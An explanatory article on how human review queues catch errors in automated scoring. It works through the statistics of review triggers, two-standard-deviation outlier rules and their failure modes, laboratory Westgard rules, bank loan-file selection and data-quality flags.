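# Human review of automated scores: how cases are flagged, how long review takes and what reviewers miss

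## How a review queue works and what it is meant to make up for

In automated scoring, a machine assigns a number, grade or class to a case, such as a school essay, a blood sample or a payment being checked for fraud, and a decision rests on the result. Machines do this quickly and cheaply, but some of their scores are wrong, so organisations usually have people review some of the cases. A rule called the review trigger selects these cases, which wait in a queue until a person looks at each one and either keeps the automated score or replaces it.

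Massachusetts combines computer and human scoring of the essays in its school tests in two ways, according to *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, a page from the state's education department (DESE). For grades 3 to 8, a computer gives the first score and trained people score 10% of the essays again. In grade 10, a computer and a person each score every essay.

Organisations often count human review as a safeguard against the scorer's errors. An auditor would call it a compensating control, meaning a safeguard that stands in for one that is missing or too weak. Review makes up for a scorer that is not reliable enough to use unchecked.

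### One case from score to decision

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, follows an invented bank statement through most of the stages of a review system. The paper proposes a design and reports no measurements.

The statement lists a payroll payment of 480,000 rupees leaving the account. The machine reads the digits correctly but misses the minus sign, so it records the payment as money coming in. A separate program then recalculates the running balance. The account held 2,610,250 rupees before the payment, so the machine's reading implies a new balance of 3,090,250, but the statement shows 2,130,250. This mismatch triggers a review, whatever the confidence score of the machine's reading.

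The system now places the case in the queue together with what a reviewer needs to judge it: the relevant piece of the page image, the machine's reading, the column the figure came from, the machine's confidence and the failed balance check. Nothing goes into the accounts while the case waits. Commercial services follow much the same sequence. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, documents a review loop for its form-reading software in which the system offers a task to workers, the workers review it and the system stores their results. (According to AWS's *HumanLoopConfig*, the review service behind that loop has taken no new customers since it entered maintenance mode in July 2026.)

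The reviewer compares the image with the reading, then confirms the reading, corrects the sign, or marks the document as ambiguous and escalates it. If the reviewer replaces the automated score, which is called an override, they record a reason. The final amount then goes to the accounts. Lonkar wants organisations to count four outcomes separately: the reviewer corrects a machine error, accepts a machine error, changes a correct reading, or escalates a case nobody can yet settle. False alarms, where the reviewer rightly leaves a flagged but correct score unchanged, belong on the list as a fifth outcome.

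Reviewers' decisions can also be used to update the automated scorer. Massachusetts builds its essay scorer from thousands of essays that people have already scored, and a review queue produces more of them. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* lists getting human scores back early enough to reprogram the engine as a future task. Updating the scorer this way can also build reviewers' mistakes into it. *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, recommends logging what reviewers decide and why, and keeping a way to overturn the decisions of "one rogue human reviewer".

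### What sends a case to a person

Six kinds of trigger are in common use, and many systems combine several.

- Distance from the mean sends a case to review when its score lies unusually far from the average, often more than two standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their mean).
- A data-quality flag marks an input or a measurement that looks defective, whatever score it received; AWS, for instance, lets customers send a form to review when the software cannot find an important field.
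- Low confidence means that the machine's own estimate of how likely its score is to be right, its confidence score, falls below a set level.
- Disagreement between scorers arises when two machines, or a machine and a person, give the same case different scores.
- Closeness to a pass mark picks out the cases in which a small error would change the outcome.
- Random selection lets chance choose cases, flagged or not, so that the organisation can audit the scorer as a whole.

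*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) gives a formal argument for reviewing borderline cases. It models a machine that sorts cases into two classes and gives each case a probability. With a fixed review budget, the best policy in that model is to review the cases whose probability is closest to one half. The model makes the strong assumption that reviewers make no mistakes.

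Designers have to build a mechanism for passing unusual cases to a person. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), lists the belief that systems will hand over such cases by themselves as one of several flawed assumptions about oversight. Without that mechanism, a system may register high uncertainty and still carry on.

### Before or after the decision, every case or some

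In the payroll example, the posting is held until the reviewer has checked it, so the error never reaches the accounts. Auditors call a control preventive if it stops errors and detective if it finds errors that have already happened. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board observes in *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a company's controls over its financial reporting, that effective systems often combine the two. The EDPS regards oversight of a running system as the most consequential kind, because the operator can still step in before an output takes effect. Review before a decision takes effect delays every flagged case. Review afterwards lets decisions go out at once, but somebody then has to undo the wrong ones. For example, Menchaca (2026) reported in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* that thousands of reading results improved after people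 rescored the answers.

Massachusetts sends preliminary results to school districts and gives them time to report problems. In mid-July 2025, a teacher in Lowell noticed scores that did not fit the essays, including a zero out of seven that an assistant superintendent re-rated as a six. Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) that a technical issue had affected roughly 1,400 of 750,000 essays. The state resolved it in early August, after the wrong scores had reached districts but before the autumn, when families usually receive full reports.

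How many cases people read is a separate choice from when they read them. If a person reads every essay, as in grade 10, review doesn't depend on a trigger to flag errors, but the organisation pays for a human reading of every essay. Reading only flagged cases removes most of that labour, but reviewers can then catch an error only if the trigger flags the case. In the lower grades, people check 10% of essays, mainly to monitor the automated scorer. The other 90% keep the machine's score without a human reading, except for essays the computer cannot score, which go to a person.

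### What a compensating control has to do

The fullest definition of a compensating control comes from data security. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), which governs firms that handle payment card data, allows such a control when a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint prevents a firm from meeting a requirement as written and the firm has sufficiently reduced the resulting risk by other means. NIST, the US standards institute, has a shorter test in its glossary entry *compensating controls*, which requires the substitute to give "equivalent or comparable protection".

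The council requires the substitute to match the intent and rigour of the original requirement and to offset the risk that requirement was meant to counter. The substitute must go beyond what the rules already demand for the item in question. It must also work now and in future, so a firm cannot use it to make up for a task it missed two quarters ago. In the council's example, a firm that sends administrators' passwords over its network unencrypted cannot count its rules on password complexity and lockout as compensation, since neither stops anyone from intercepting a password.

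It is easy to set up a review of automated scores that guards against the wrong risk. If an essay scorer tends to undermark unconventional but good writing, having people review only blank or garbled scripts may be useful, but it doesn't address that problem.

A firm permitted to use a substitute control must state on the council's worksheet its constraint, the objective of the original control, the added risk, how it validated and tested the substitute, and how it will maintain it. An assessor re-examines the substitute at each annual assessment. The council repeats in *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* that an assessor who helped design a control cannot also assess it. For human review, the ICO expects a documented test plan with a sampling method, a sample size, a target accuracy and a tolerance. It also expects a log of overrides with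 reasons and a caseload that reviewers can manage.

In financial auditing, the PCAOB standard also requires a compensating control to be precise enough to prevent or detect an error large enough to matter. If the 1,400 essays affected by the Massachusetts fault had been spread evenly, about 140 would have appeared among some 75,000 human second readings, or fewer than one in 500. Average agreement between people and the machine would hardly have changed, even though the error was enormous for a pupil who received a zero. Checking average agreement can therefore be precise enough to monitor a scorer but not to protect individual pupils.

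The PCAOB also requires auditors to test a control directly, rather than conclude that it works because other checks found no errors. A review queue that turns up few problems is therefore weak evidence that the scores are good.

### Review rate, yield, capture rate and residual error

Judging how well a review queue makes up for an unreliable scorer requires four quantities. The review rate is the share of all cases that go to a person. The yield is the share of reviewed cases in which the automated score was wrong. The capture rate is the share of all wrong automated scores that the trigger sends to review. The residual error is the share of final scores that are still wrong after review.

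Take an invented batch of 1,000 cases in which the machine got 100 wrong and the trigger flagged 40.

| | Automated score wrong | Automated score right | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to review | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Not sent to review | 68 | 892 | 960 |
| All cases | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The review rate is 40 in 1,000, or 4%. The yield is 80%, since 32 of the 40 flagged scores are wrong. The capture rate is only 32 in 100, and a manager who looked only at the queue would see the high yield but not the 68 wrong scores that were never flagged. Even if the reviewers correct every error they see, those 68 remain, so review lowers the error rate from 10% to 6.8%.

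This trigger is good at its job. Forty cases drawn at random would contain about four errors, an eighth as many. The queue is simply too small for the number of errors, as a short formula makes plain:

capture rate = yield × review rate ÷ error rate

In this batch, the capture rate is 0.80 × 0.04 ÷ 0.10 = 0.32. Because yield cannot exceed 100%, a trigger that flags 4% of cases can capture at most 40% of the errors here. Suppose the organisation loosens the rule until it flags 200 cases, five times as many as before, and 70 of them are wrong. The yield falls to 35%, which makes the queue look much less efficient, but the capture rate rises to 70% and perfect reviewers would leave a residual error of 3%.

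*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), a study of evaluations that AI models grade, describes a real queue with a low yield but a much higher capture rate. The queue held 2,222 of 26,710 AI judgments and contained 263 of the 487 verdicts that pointed in the wrong direction. The review rate was therefore 8.3%, the capture rate 54% and the yield about 12%. Roughly seven of every eight cases in the queue were false alarms, if only verdicts in the wrong direction count as errors.

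How much review an organisation needs depends on more than the scorer's accuracy. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on audits of patient records, with a policy that either accepted a finished audit or sent it to a clinician. On their own, two of the systems were right in 72.8% and 72.5% of cases. To meet the same 76% reliability target on fresh cases, clinicians had to review 39.2% of one system's audits and 29.6% of the other's.

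### Three ways for an error to get through

The trigger can miss errors, as it missed 68 in the table, and it may miss some kinds more than others. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) describes a small pilot in which reviewers could see a fifth of the cases. The queue included every answer with an altered number but none that distorted the scope of a claim. More careful reviewers would not have caught the distorted claims, because those answers never reached them. In the PCAOB's terms, this is a deficiency in design, because the control can run exactly as planned and still not meet its objective.

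Review can also come too late. If a quarter of the 32 captured errors are still in the queue when the decisions take effect, reviewers can stop at most 24.

Reviewers can also make mistakes, either by accepting the machine's error, which people tend to do when they trust its output too readily, or by changing a score that was right. Suppose reviewers correct 18 of those 24 errors and wrongly change one of the eight false alarms. Then 83 of the 1,000 decisions rest on a wrong score, compared with 100 without review, and the queue's yield is still 80%.

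## Flagging scores that lie two standard deviations from the mean

A trigger based on distance from the mean is easy to set up, because it needs neither a second scorer nor a record of past mistakes. The organisation works out the average score and the standard deviation (SD), then gives each case a z-score:

z = (x − mean) ÷ SD

On a test with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation (SD) of 10, an essay that scores 85 is 2.5 SDs above the mean, so its z-score is 2.5. Under the two-SD rule, a person reviews every case with a z-score above 2 or below −2. On this test, those are the essays that score above 80 or below 40.

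The number of flagged scores depends on how the scores are distributed. In a normal distribution (the bell curve), 4.55% of scores lie more than 2 SDs from the mean and 0.27% lie more than 3 SDs away. By Chebyshev's bound, at most 1/k² of the values in any distribution with a finite SD lie k or more SDs from the mean, which is 25% at 2 SDs and 11% at 3. A batch of essays reaches the 25% limit if, for example, three quarters score exactly 60 and the rest split evenly between 40 and 80. The SD is then 10, and a quarter of the scores are exactly 2 SDs from the mean. If scores are spread evenly from lowest to highest, none is more than about 1.7 SDs from the mean, so the rule flags none of them.

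This calculation doesn't account for how many scores are wrong. Even if every score were correct and the scores followed a normal distribution, 4,550 of every 100,000 cases would still go to review, all of them false alarms.

### Which spread the SD describes

The standard deviation of all scores mostly reflects real differences between cases, such as how well pupils write, so a large z-score mainly picks out unusual pupils. An organisation can instead compare each essay with others from the same school or on the same question, so that the good essays from a strong school no longer all stand out. These groups are smaller, though, and a fault that affects a whole group also shifts its mean, so the comparison won't detect it.

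The gap between two scorers is often a better quantity to watch than the score itself, because a pupil's ability affects both scores and largely cancels out, but it requires a second score for every case. Suppose scores have an SD of 10 points and the gap between the machine and a second scorer has an SD of 4. A 10-point error by the machine is then 1 SD of the scores but 2.5 SDs of the gaps. Under the bell curve, a two-SD rule catches 16% of such errors if it uses the scores and 69% if it uses the gaps.

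Running the same case through the scorer many times also gives an SD, which measures how unstable the scorer is. This helps find erratic scoring, but it can't reveal consistent errors unless somebody knows the right answer, because a scorer that makes the same mistake on every run shows no spread.

A rule based on standard deviations (SDs) can miss large errors if it uses the wrong SD. *Patient-based quality control for glucometers* describes blood-glucose meters at a Singapore hospital. For a test solution of 2.5 mmol/L, the manufacturer's limits allowed readings from 1.7 to 3.3. The SD of the hospital's own repeated measurements was only 0.075, and by the study's calculation the upper limit was 13 of those SDs from the mean. A meter reading 0.8 mmol/L too high, an error of about a third, would have exceeded that limit roughly 1% of the time.

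### What the rule catches in 100,000 scores

In a hypothetical batch of 100,000 scores, 2,000 are wrong. The correct scores follow a bell curve, and their mean and standard deviation (SD) set the limits. If every wrong score is 1 SD too high, it crosses the upper limit only when the correct score would have been more than 1 SD above the mean. That is true of about 16% of cases, so the rule flags 320 of the 2,000 errors. It also flags 4.55% of the 98,000 correct scores, or 4,459.

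| Size of each error | Limit | Wrong scores flagged | Correct scores flagged | Yield | Capture rate | Residual error if reviewers are perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 SD | 2 SD | 320 | 4,459 | 6.7% | 16% | 1.68% |
| 1 SD | 3 SD | 46 | 265 | 15% | 2.3% | 1.95% |
| 3 SD | 2 SD | 1,683 | 4,459 | 27% | 84% | 0.32% |
| 3 SD | 3 SD | 1,000 | 265 | 79% | 50% | 1.00% |

When errors are 1 SD in size and the limit is 2 SDs, reviewers read 4,779 cases and correct about 320 errors, which lowers the error rate from 2% to 1.68%. A random sample of the same size would contain about 96 errors, so the rule finds more than three times as many, but 1,680 wrong scores remain. Raising the limit to 3 SDs cuts the number of cases to read by more than 90% and more than doubles the share of flagged cases that are wrong, but reviewers then see very few of the errors. Lowering it to 1 SD would catch about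 half of the errors, but reviewers would have to read about 32,000 cases.

The same rule looks respectable when errors are large. It captures 84% of errors of 3 SDs, though nearly three quarters of the queue is still false alarms. An organisation therefore can't judge a two-SD rule without some idea of how big its scorer's errors are, and the scores alone do not reveal that. (Nor does the number two reflect what an error costs; thresholds built on costs need a different calculation.)

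### Unusual scores and wrong scores

Large batches produce extreme scores even without mistakes. In *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, a handbook for quality-control staff, the statisticians Boris Iglewicz and David Hoaglin (1993) calculate that a single correct value has a 0.135% chance of lying 3 or more standard deviations above the mean. The chance rises to 5.3% for the largest of 40 correct values and 12.6% for the largest of 100. Among the 98,000 correct scores in the invented batch, about 132 would lie that high.

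In medicine, an extreme result is often the one that matters most. A dangerously ill patient is likely to have a dangerously abnormal blood test, yet many laboratories have automatically repeated such tests in case the machine was wrong. In *An examination of the usefulness of repeat testing practices*, Deetz, Nolan and Scott (2012) examined 25,553 repeated results from just three months to learn whether their hospital needed to do this. Comparing a result with the same patient's earlier one distinguishes illness from error better than comparing it with other people's results.

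Wrong scores can also fall within the normal range. Iglewicz and Hoaglin give an invented set of 20 readings, four of which are wrong because somebody set the instrument incorrectly. One of the four, 17.64, is an obvious outlier. The other three lie between 7.3 and 8, as do all the correct readings, so no rule based on distance could find them. A reviewer who only corrects the 17.64 will miss these three errors, but can recover all four readings by finding the faulty setting. Iglewicz and Hoaglin call outliers of this sort the "tip of the iceberg" and advise recording their causes even when the explanation is trivial.

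The mistaken zero in Lowell would also be hard to find this way, because a zero is not unusual on a question where many pupils score zero, and a z-score contains no information about the essay itself.

### Lopsided scores

The two-SD rule sets its limits at equal distances above and below the mean, which suits a bell curve but few other distributions. On an easy test with a maximum of 100, a mean of 85 and an SD of 10, the upper limit is 105. No essay can score above that, so the rule cannot flag inflated scores among the top marks.

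The two-standard-deviation rule works poorly for sums of money, because most payments are small and a few are very large. In an exponential distribution, a simple model of such data, the standard deviation equals the mean, so the upper limit is three times the average payment and the lower limit is below zero. The rule therefore flags 5% of correct payments, all of them large, and never flags a payment for being too small, such as one the machine recorded with a digit missing.

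Iglewicz and Hoaglin list a wrong assumption about the distribution as a common source of apparent outliers. They recommend fitting a suitable distribution or transforming the data, for instance by taking logarithms, before applying any limit. Taking logarithms helps if the results follow a bell curve, but it doesn't help with a test on which a quarter of the class has full marks.

### Errors that hide themselves

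So far the limits have come from correct scores alone. In practice an organisation usually calculates the mean and SD from the whole batch, errors included, and large errors pull the mean towards themselves and inflate the SD. Statisticians call the result masking: the outliers widen the limits that should have exposed them. (Swamping is the reverse, in which outliers shift the limits so far that correct values look odd.)

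A two-standard-deviation rule can miss obvious outliers. In a set of ten numbers from Iglewicz and Hoaglin, eight lie between 2.1 and 2.6, and the other two are 8.2 and 8.3. The two large numbers have z-scores of only 1.87 and 1.91, so the rule flags neither.

In the batch of 100,000, masking is mild. If all 2,000 errors are 3 SDs upwards and the organisation takes its limits from the full batch, the rule captures about 1,560 of them instead of 1,683. But if the scorer deteriorates until 20,000 scores are wrong by that amount, the SD of the batch grows by more than half, which raises the upper limit, and the capture rate drops from 84% to about 23%. The yield meanwhile rises above 90%, because few correct scores now lie outside the limits, so the flagging looks accurate even though more than 15,000 errors go unreviewed. This is a serious defect in a control meant to make up for an unreliable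 scorer, because the control catches a smaller share of errors as the scorer gets worse.

Small groups suffer most. With n values in a group, no z-score can exceed

(n − 1) ÷ √n

however extreme the value. To see why, imagine five essays, four of which score 70 while the fifth gets a zero through a fault. The mean is 56 and the SD, with the usual division by n − 1, is 31.3. The zero therefore has a z-score of −1.79, and that is as far out as one value in five can get. Replacing the zero with minus a million would change nothing, because the SD would grow in the same proportion. A two-SD rule can never fire in a group of five or fewer, and a three-SD rule needs at least 11 values.

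Several bad values together lower the ceiling further. Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, came across this while studying more than 45,000 groups of computer disks, each with 14 disks, in backup systems. They scored each disk by how busy it was compared with the rest of its group, hoping to find failing ones. The z-scores stopped dead at 3.474. The team that supplied the data put this down to some physical constraint, but 13 ÷ √14 is 3.474, so the ceiling came from the formula. For k equal outliers among n values, Chamness and Traylor prove that the largest possible z-score is

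√((n − 1)(n − k) ÷ (nk))

If two disks in a group of 14 are equally overworked, each can lie at most 2.36 standard deviations from the mean. With three, the limit is 1.85, so a two-SD rule could never flag them. An engineer would most want to hear about that case, because these groups could survive the loss of two disks but not of a third.

In a larger group, outliers can lie more SDs from the mean only if the share of bad values stays small. For five equal outliers to pass 2 SDs, the group needs at least 26 members. In a very large batch, equal outliers can lie at most √((1 − p) ÷ p) SDs from the mean, where p is the share of bad values, and this limit falls below 2 once p exceeds a fifth. If a fault shifts more than a fifth of a batch by the same large amount, and the other scores barely vary, the rule flags none of the shifted scores.

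### Medians and percentiles instead

The obvious repair is to measure centre and spread with quantities that a few wild values cannot move. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the usual choice. To calculate it, take the median of the scores, work out how far each score lies from that median, and take the median of those distances. Iglewicz and Hoaglin then define a modified z-score:

modified z = 0.6745 × (x − median) ÷ MAD

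The modified z-score is a score's distance from the median, multiplied by 0.6745 and divided by the median absolute deviation, which is the median of all the scores' distances from the median. The factor 0.6745 puts the result on the same scale as an ordinary z-score when the data follow a bell curve. Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest flagging any score whose modified z-score is above 3.5 or below -3.5.

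For the ten numbers above, the median is 2.45 and the MAD is 0.15. The two outliers have modified z-scores of about 26, and none of the other eight exceeds 1.6. One infinite value makes a mean or an SD infinite, while the median and the MAD stay finite until about half the data are bad. In the batch with 20,000 errors, limits at two modified SDs would catch roughly half the errors, about twice as many as ordinary limits but well short of the 84% caught by limits from clean data.

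Oracle's software documentation page *Median and Median Absolute Deviation Method (MAD)* warns that the MAD can flag values too readily. In a second example from Iglewicz and Hoaglin, nine of ten values lie between 0.76 and 1.11 and the tenth is 2.34. The modified score flags the 2.34, but it also flags the 0.76 with a score of −4.72, although that value's ordinary z-score is only about −0.8. A reviewer then has to check the 0.76, which may be an error or just the lowest of a group of close values.

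Flagging scores by the median absolute deviation (MAD) can fail on a coarse scale. If 60% of essays on a four-point scale score 2, the median is 2 and the MAD is zero, so the formula divides by zero. Software that treats any score other than 2 as infinitely far from the median would send 40% of the essays to review. The MAD also doesn't correct for skew, so a limit of 3.5 flags about 4% of correct values in exponentially distributed data, compared with 0.05% in normally distributed data.

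Percentile limits require no assumptions about the shape of the score distribution. The organisation reviews, for example, the highest and lowest 2.5% of scores. This covers both ends of a lopsided distribution and makes the workload predictable, which helps when the number of reviewers is fixed. However, limits recalculated for each batch flag 5% of scores regardless of how many the automated scorer got wrong. They also need plenty of data, because the top 2.5% of 40 essays is one essay.

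The related boxplot rule also lets the number of flags vary. It flags any value that lies outside the middle half of the data by more than 1.5 times the width of that half. According to Iglewicz and Hoaglin, the rule flags at least one value in 23% of samples of 20 and 52% of samples of 100, even when all the values are correct and normally distributed. With a threshold of three times the width, these figures fall to 1.1% and 0.3%.

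None of these methods can find an error that leaves a score looking ordinary. Setting the limits from an earlier period when the scorer was known to work, and keeping them fixed, does help against masking. If the scorer then goes wrong, more cases cross the limits.

### Seventy years of control samples

Clinical laboratories regularly test control samples with known expected values alongside patients' blood and plot the control results on a chart. *Internal quality control* (Ricós, Fernandez-Calle and colleagues, 2022) traces the practice of setting the chart's limits at two standard deviations from the mean back to the 1950s. If a control falls outside these limits, the laboratory may reject the run, holding back the patients' results while it looks for a fault.

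Laboratory quality control is one of the settings best suited to the two-standard-deviation rule. Laboratories test the same control material from day to day, so the standard deviation describes repeated measurements of one material, and an unusual result points to a problem with the machine or the material rather than to an unusual patient. Even so, the rule has caused laboratories trouble with false alarms for decades.

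The trouble comes from multiplication. A correct control has a 95.45% chance of staying inside the limits, so with n controls the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.9545ⁿ

The formula gives 4.6% for one control, 8.9% for two and 13.0% for three. Gruber, Hausch and Mueller (2024), in *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory*, report the same three figures and call the rate unacceptably high for a rule that stops work by default. James Westgard, in *QC*, gives 9% for two controls, 14% for three and 18% for four, based on computer simulations from the 1970s. His last two figures are slightly above the formula's, but the difference doesn't matter in practice.

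False alarms add up quickly across a whole laboratory. Gruber and colleagues give the example of a laboratory that runs 20 different tests with two controls each. It should expect an average of 1.8 false alarms per round, with an 84% chance of at least one. The same problem can arise in essay scoring. If a machine scores five separate qualities of each essay and any one of them can trigger a review, up to 21% of correctly scored essays could be flagged. The true figure would normally be lower, because good writers tend to do well on several qualities at once.

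Many laboratories respond to an alarm by testing the control again. Gruber and colleagues object that repeating the test on the same vial cannot show whether there was a random error, since the second result will probably fall within the limits either way. A repeat passes about 95% of the time if nothing is wrong, and still passes half the time if the machine has drifted by 2 SDs.

### The multirule reply

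In the early 1980s James Westgard proposed replacing the single limit with a combination of rules, now known as the Westgard rules. The classic set rejects a run if any of the following happens:

- one control lies more than 3 SDs from the mean;
- two in a row lie more than 2 SDs out on the same side;
- one lies more than 2 SDs above the mean and another more than 2 SDs below it;
- four in a row lie more than 1 SD out on the same side;
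- ten in a row fall on the same side of the mean.

The rules about runs of results are meant to detect persistent deviations, which rarely occur by chance. Two correct controls both fall beyond the same 2 SD limit about one time in a thousand. In the original scheme, when a single control fell beyond 2 SDs, staff checked the other rules but did not reject anything for that reason alone.

Comparing the plain two-SD rule with just the first two rules on the list, for a pair of controls, shows what the laboratory gains and loses.

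| State of the machine | Chance that the 2 SD rule fires | Chance that either of the first two rules fires |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 8.9% | 0.6% |
| Both controls shifted by 2 SDs | 75% | 41% |
| Both controls shifted by 3 SDs | 97% | 87% |

The combination nearly eliminates false alarms but misses more of the moderate faults in any single check. If a fault persists, the next check may catch it, and the rules for four and ten results in a row are meant to detect small, persistent shifts. But a brief fault may end before the next check, as Gruber and colleagues point out, and then no rule about sequences will detect it.

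That limits what other organisations can copy. A run of high results is good evidence that a scorer has drifted, and an essay-scoring programme could check for one by having the machine score essays whose scores are already agreed. Such a run can't be used to tell which pupils' essays the machine got wrong, so it is a better reason to stop and rescore a batch than to decide about a single essay.

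*Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* sets a design target of detecting more than 90% of errors with less than 5% false rejection. A single wide limit can meet or nearly meet that target on a precise instrument. *Management of Cytomegalovirus, Epstein-Barr Virus, and HIV Viral Load Quality Control Data* reports that for one virus test at a Michigan laboratory, a 3.5 SD limit had an 86.0% chance of detecting an error and a 0.1% chance of a false rejection. Tightening the limit to 3 SDs raised the chance of detection to 96.6%. These figures hold only for normally distributed data.

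They also depend on a stable mean. *A modified quality control protocol for infectious disease serology* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied three of the Westgard rules to six months of control results for five infection markers, including HIV and hepatitis B, at a Chinese hospital. The median false rejection rate was 43%. A major cause was new batches of the chemicals used in the tests. Of 88 batch changes, 57 moved the average control result by more than 1 SD and 22 by more than 3. The study counted any alarm as false unless a control had crossed from negative to positive or the reverse, so the 43% probably includes some real drift.

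Wang and colleagues responded by recalculating the mean after each change of batch and dropping the lower limit for negative controls, where a very low reading does no harm. Over the next six months, their version had a median false rejection rate of 15%, compared with 26% for the Westgard rules. An essay scorer's mean would also need recalculating after an update or a new set of questions. But if the new version scores everyone too harshly, recalculating the mean makes that error part of the baseline. The hospital guarded against this by testing separate reference materials alongside its controls.

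### What laboratories were doing in 2025

Laboratories have been slow to give up the 2 SD limit. Sten Westgard (2025) reports in *2025 Great Global QC Survey Results* that 52% of responding laboratories used 2 SD limits on all their tests, down from 59% in 2021. The share using them on at least some tests fell from 85% to 80%. Most laboratories used the limit to reject runs, either alone or in combination with warnings, although its defenders often describe it as only a warning. A third of laboratories had a control out of limits at least once a day, up from 22.7% in 2021. When that happened, three quarters repeated the control, and just over 5% said they kept repeating it until they got an acceptable result.

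The survey comes from people with a stake in the debate over 2 SD limits. The Westgard name has been associated with opposition to these limits since the 1980s, and the business behind it sells products and services to laboratories. Thermo Fisher, which makes control materials, supported the survey. In *What we get rong about Westgard Rules* (April 2025), Sten Westgard wrote that the limit should no longer be used even as a warning. Westgard QC's *Repeating the control* (March 2026) tells laboratories to "just stop the 1:2s", shorthand for the 2 SD rule. It reports 66% fewer false rejections when a laboratory moves from 2 SD limits with two controls to the full Westgard rules.

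None of this affects the false alarm rates. They follow from the bell curve, and Gruber and colleagues, who are outside the Westgard group, accept them. It matters more for what we can conclude from the survey. The sample of about 1,280 responses was not balanced across the world's laboratories. The United States and Puerto Rico supplied 440, compared with 289 from a region stretching from India to Australia, and 68% of all respondents worked mainly in chemistry testing.

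American laboratories also made up a larger share of respondents than in 2021, and they have more alarms. *The 2025 Great Global QC Survey USA Results* (Westgard, 2025) reports that more than 46% of them were out of limits daily or more often. Given the worldwide figure, that implies roughly a quarter of laboratories elsewhere were. Some of the worldwide increase may therefore reflect who answered, but not all of it, because the American figure itself rose from 29%.

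Westgard blames the American alarms on 2 SD limits. They surely contribute, but worldwide the use of those limits fell while alarms rose, so they can't explain the increase by themselves. Laboratories also report fewer alarms than 2 SD limits should produce. A laboratory with 20 tests and true 2 SD limits on all of them should have an alarm on most days. One likely reason for the difference is that many nominal 2 SD limits are much wider. 46% of laboratories used ranges supplied by manufacturers, and Westgard warns that such a range can turn a 2 SD limit into a 4 SD one. Those laboratories have fewer alarms but miss more errors.

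### Choosing loan files for a bank examiner

Bank regulators have to choose cases for review without a control sample. When examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, suspect a lender of overcharging minority borrowers, they read individual loan files by hand. They can read perhaps 100 to 150. *Searching for an Optimal Strategy for Identifying Files to Review* (Dietrich, 2005) tested six ways of choosing those files.

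The data were 582 approved mortgages from a real examination, 186 of them to minority borrowers. Dietrich, an OCC economist, picked some of those 186 at random, secretly raised their annual interest cost by a set amount, and counted how many of the altered loans each method put near the top of its list. He varied the number of victims and the size of the overcharge, and ran every combination 100 times. The methods were:

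- the absolute residual, the gap between what a borrower paid and what a statistical model predicted from the loan and the borrower's finances;
- the relative residual, which compares that gap with the largest one among similarly priced borrowers of the other group;
- influence, or how much the estimated effect of race changes when the model leaves the loan out;
- matched pairs, which flags a borrower if someone of the other group had a worse risk profile and paid less;
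- forward search, which fits the model to the 50 most typical loans and then adds the rest in order of how well they fit, so that outliers cannot distort it early on;
- a tree method, which keeps splitting the loans into more similar groups and gives little weight to those that still don't fit.

The absolute residual, which the OCC had mostly relied on until then, is similar to a z-score. It measures distance from an expected value, which is calculated for each borrower.

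When about nine borrowers were overcharged by 0.125 percentage points, the first 100 files on each method's list contained between 15% and 38% of them. A random draw of 100 files would find 17%. After 250 files, the range was 41% to 63%, compared with 43% for a random draw. Dietrich concluded that all six methods did about as well as a random draw for overcharges this small. When the overcharge was 3 percentage points, five of the six methods found at least eight of the nine borrowers within 100 files.

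The pattern matches the one in the batch of 100,000 scores. Interest rates on the 582 loans had an SD of 1.19 percentage points, so the small overcharge, an eighth of a point, was about a tenth of an SD, and the large one was about two and a half SDs. The small overcharge adds up to a significant sum for a borrower over the life of a mortgage, but it is too small to stand out from the ordinary differences between loans.

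Forward search performed poorly despite its protection against masking. With 177 victims, about 30% of all the loans, and an overcharge of 1 percentage point, it found an average of 35 victims in the first 100 files, when a random draw would have found about 30. Forward search and matched pairs were generally the weakest of the six methods. No method was best throughout. Influence did well with small overcharges and short lists, the two residual methods improved as overcharges grew, and the tree method was strongest when examiners could read many files.

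These results come from one lender's loans and artificial overcharges, and Dietrich cautions against generalising from them. The ranking also depends on which variables the model includes. In an earlier OCC study, Dietrich (2003) found that leaving variables out of a lending model changed which files it marked as outliers, in no consistent direction. In 2005 he advised continuing to use the absolute residual, partly because examiners already used it and it was probably the easiest to understand, and reading more files when other evidence pointed to discrimination.

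## Flagging cases by data quality

Unlike a z-score, a data-quality flag depends on what went into the automated score, such as the state of a blood sample or a gap in a form. Most of these flags look for one of the following problems:

- Missing or impossible input. Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues (2025), in *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics*, advise Croatian laboratories to hold any result that lacks the patient's age or sex.
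- Duplicates, such as an invoice entered twice or the same essay under two pupils' names.
- Contamination, for example of a blood sample with fluid from a drip.
- Instrument warnings about a clot in the sample, say, or an expired reagent.
- Inputs unlike the training data, such as a poem given to a program that learned to score persuasive essays.
- Contradictions between fields. Albumin is one of the proteins in blood, so a report that shows more albumin than total protein can't be right.

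Contamination often leaves a pattern across several measurements. Some blood tubes contain EDTA, usually as a potassium salt that binds calcium, so traces in a sample raise potassium and lower calcium. *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results* (Ünlü Gül, Özcan and colleagues, 2022) describes a Turkish hospital's software that holds samples with this pattern. The software also holds samples with very low glucose, high potassium and little sign of burst red cells, a combination that suggests the blood stood too long before testing.

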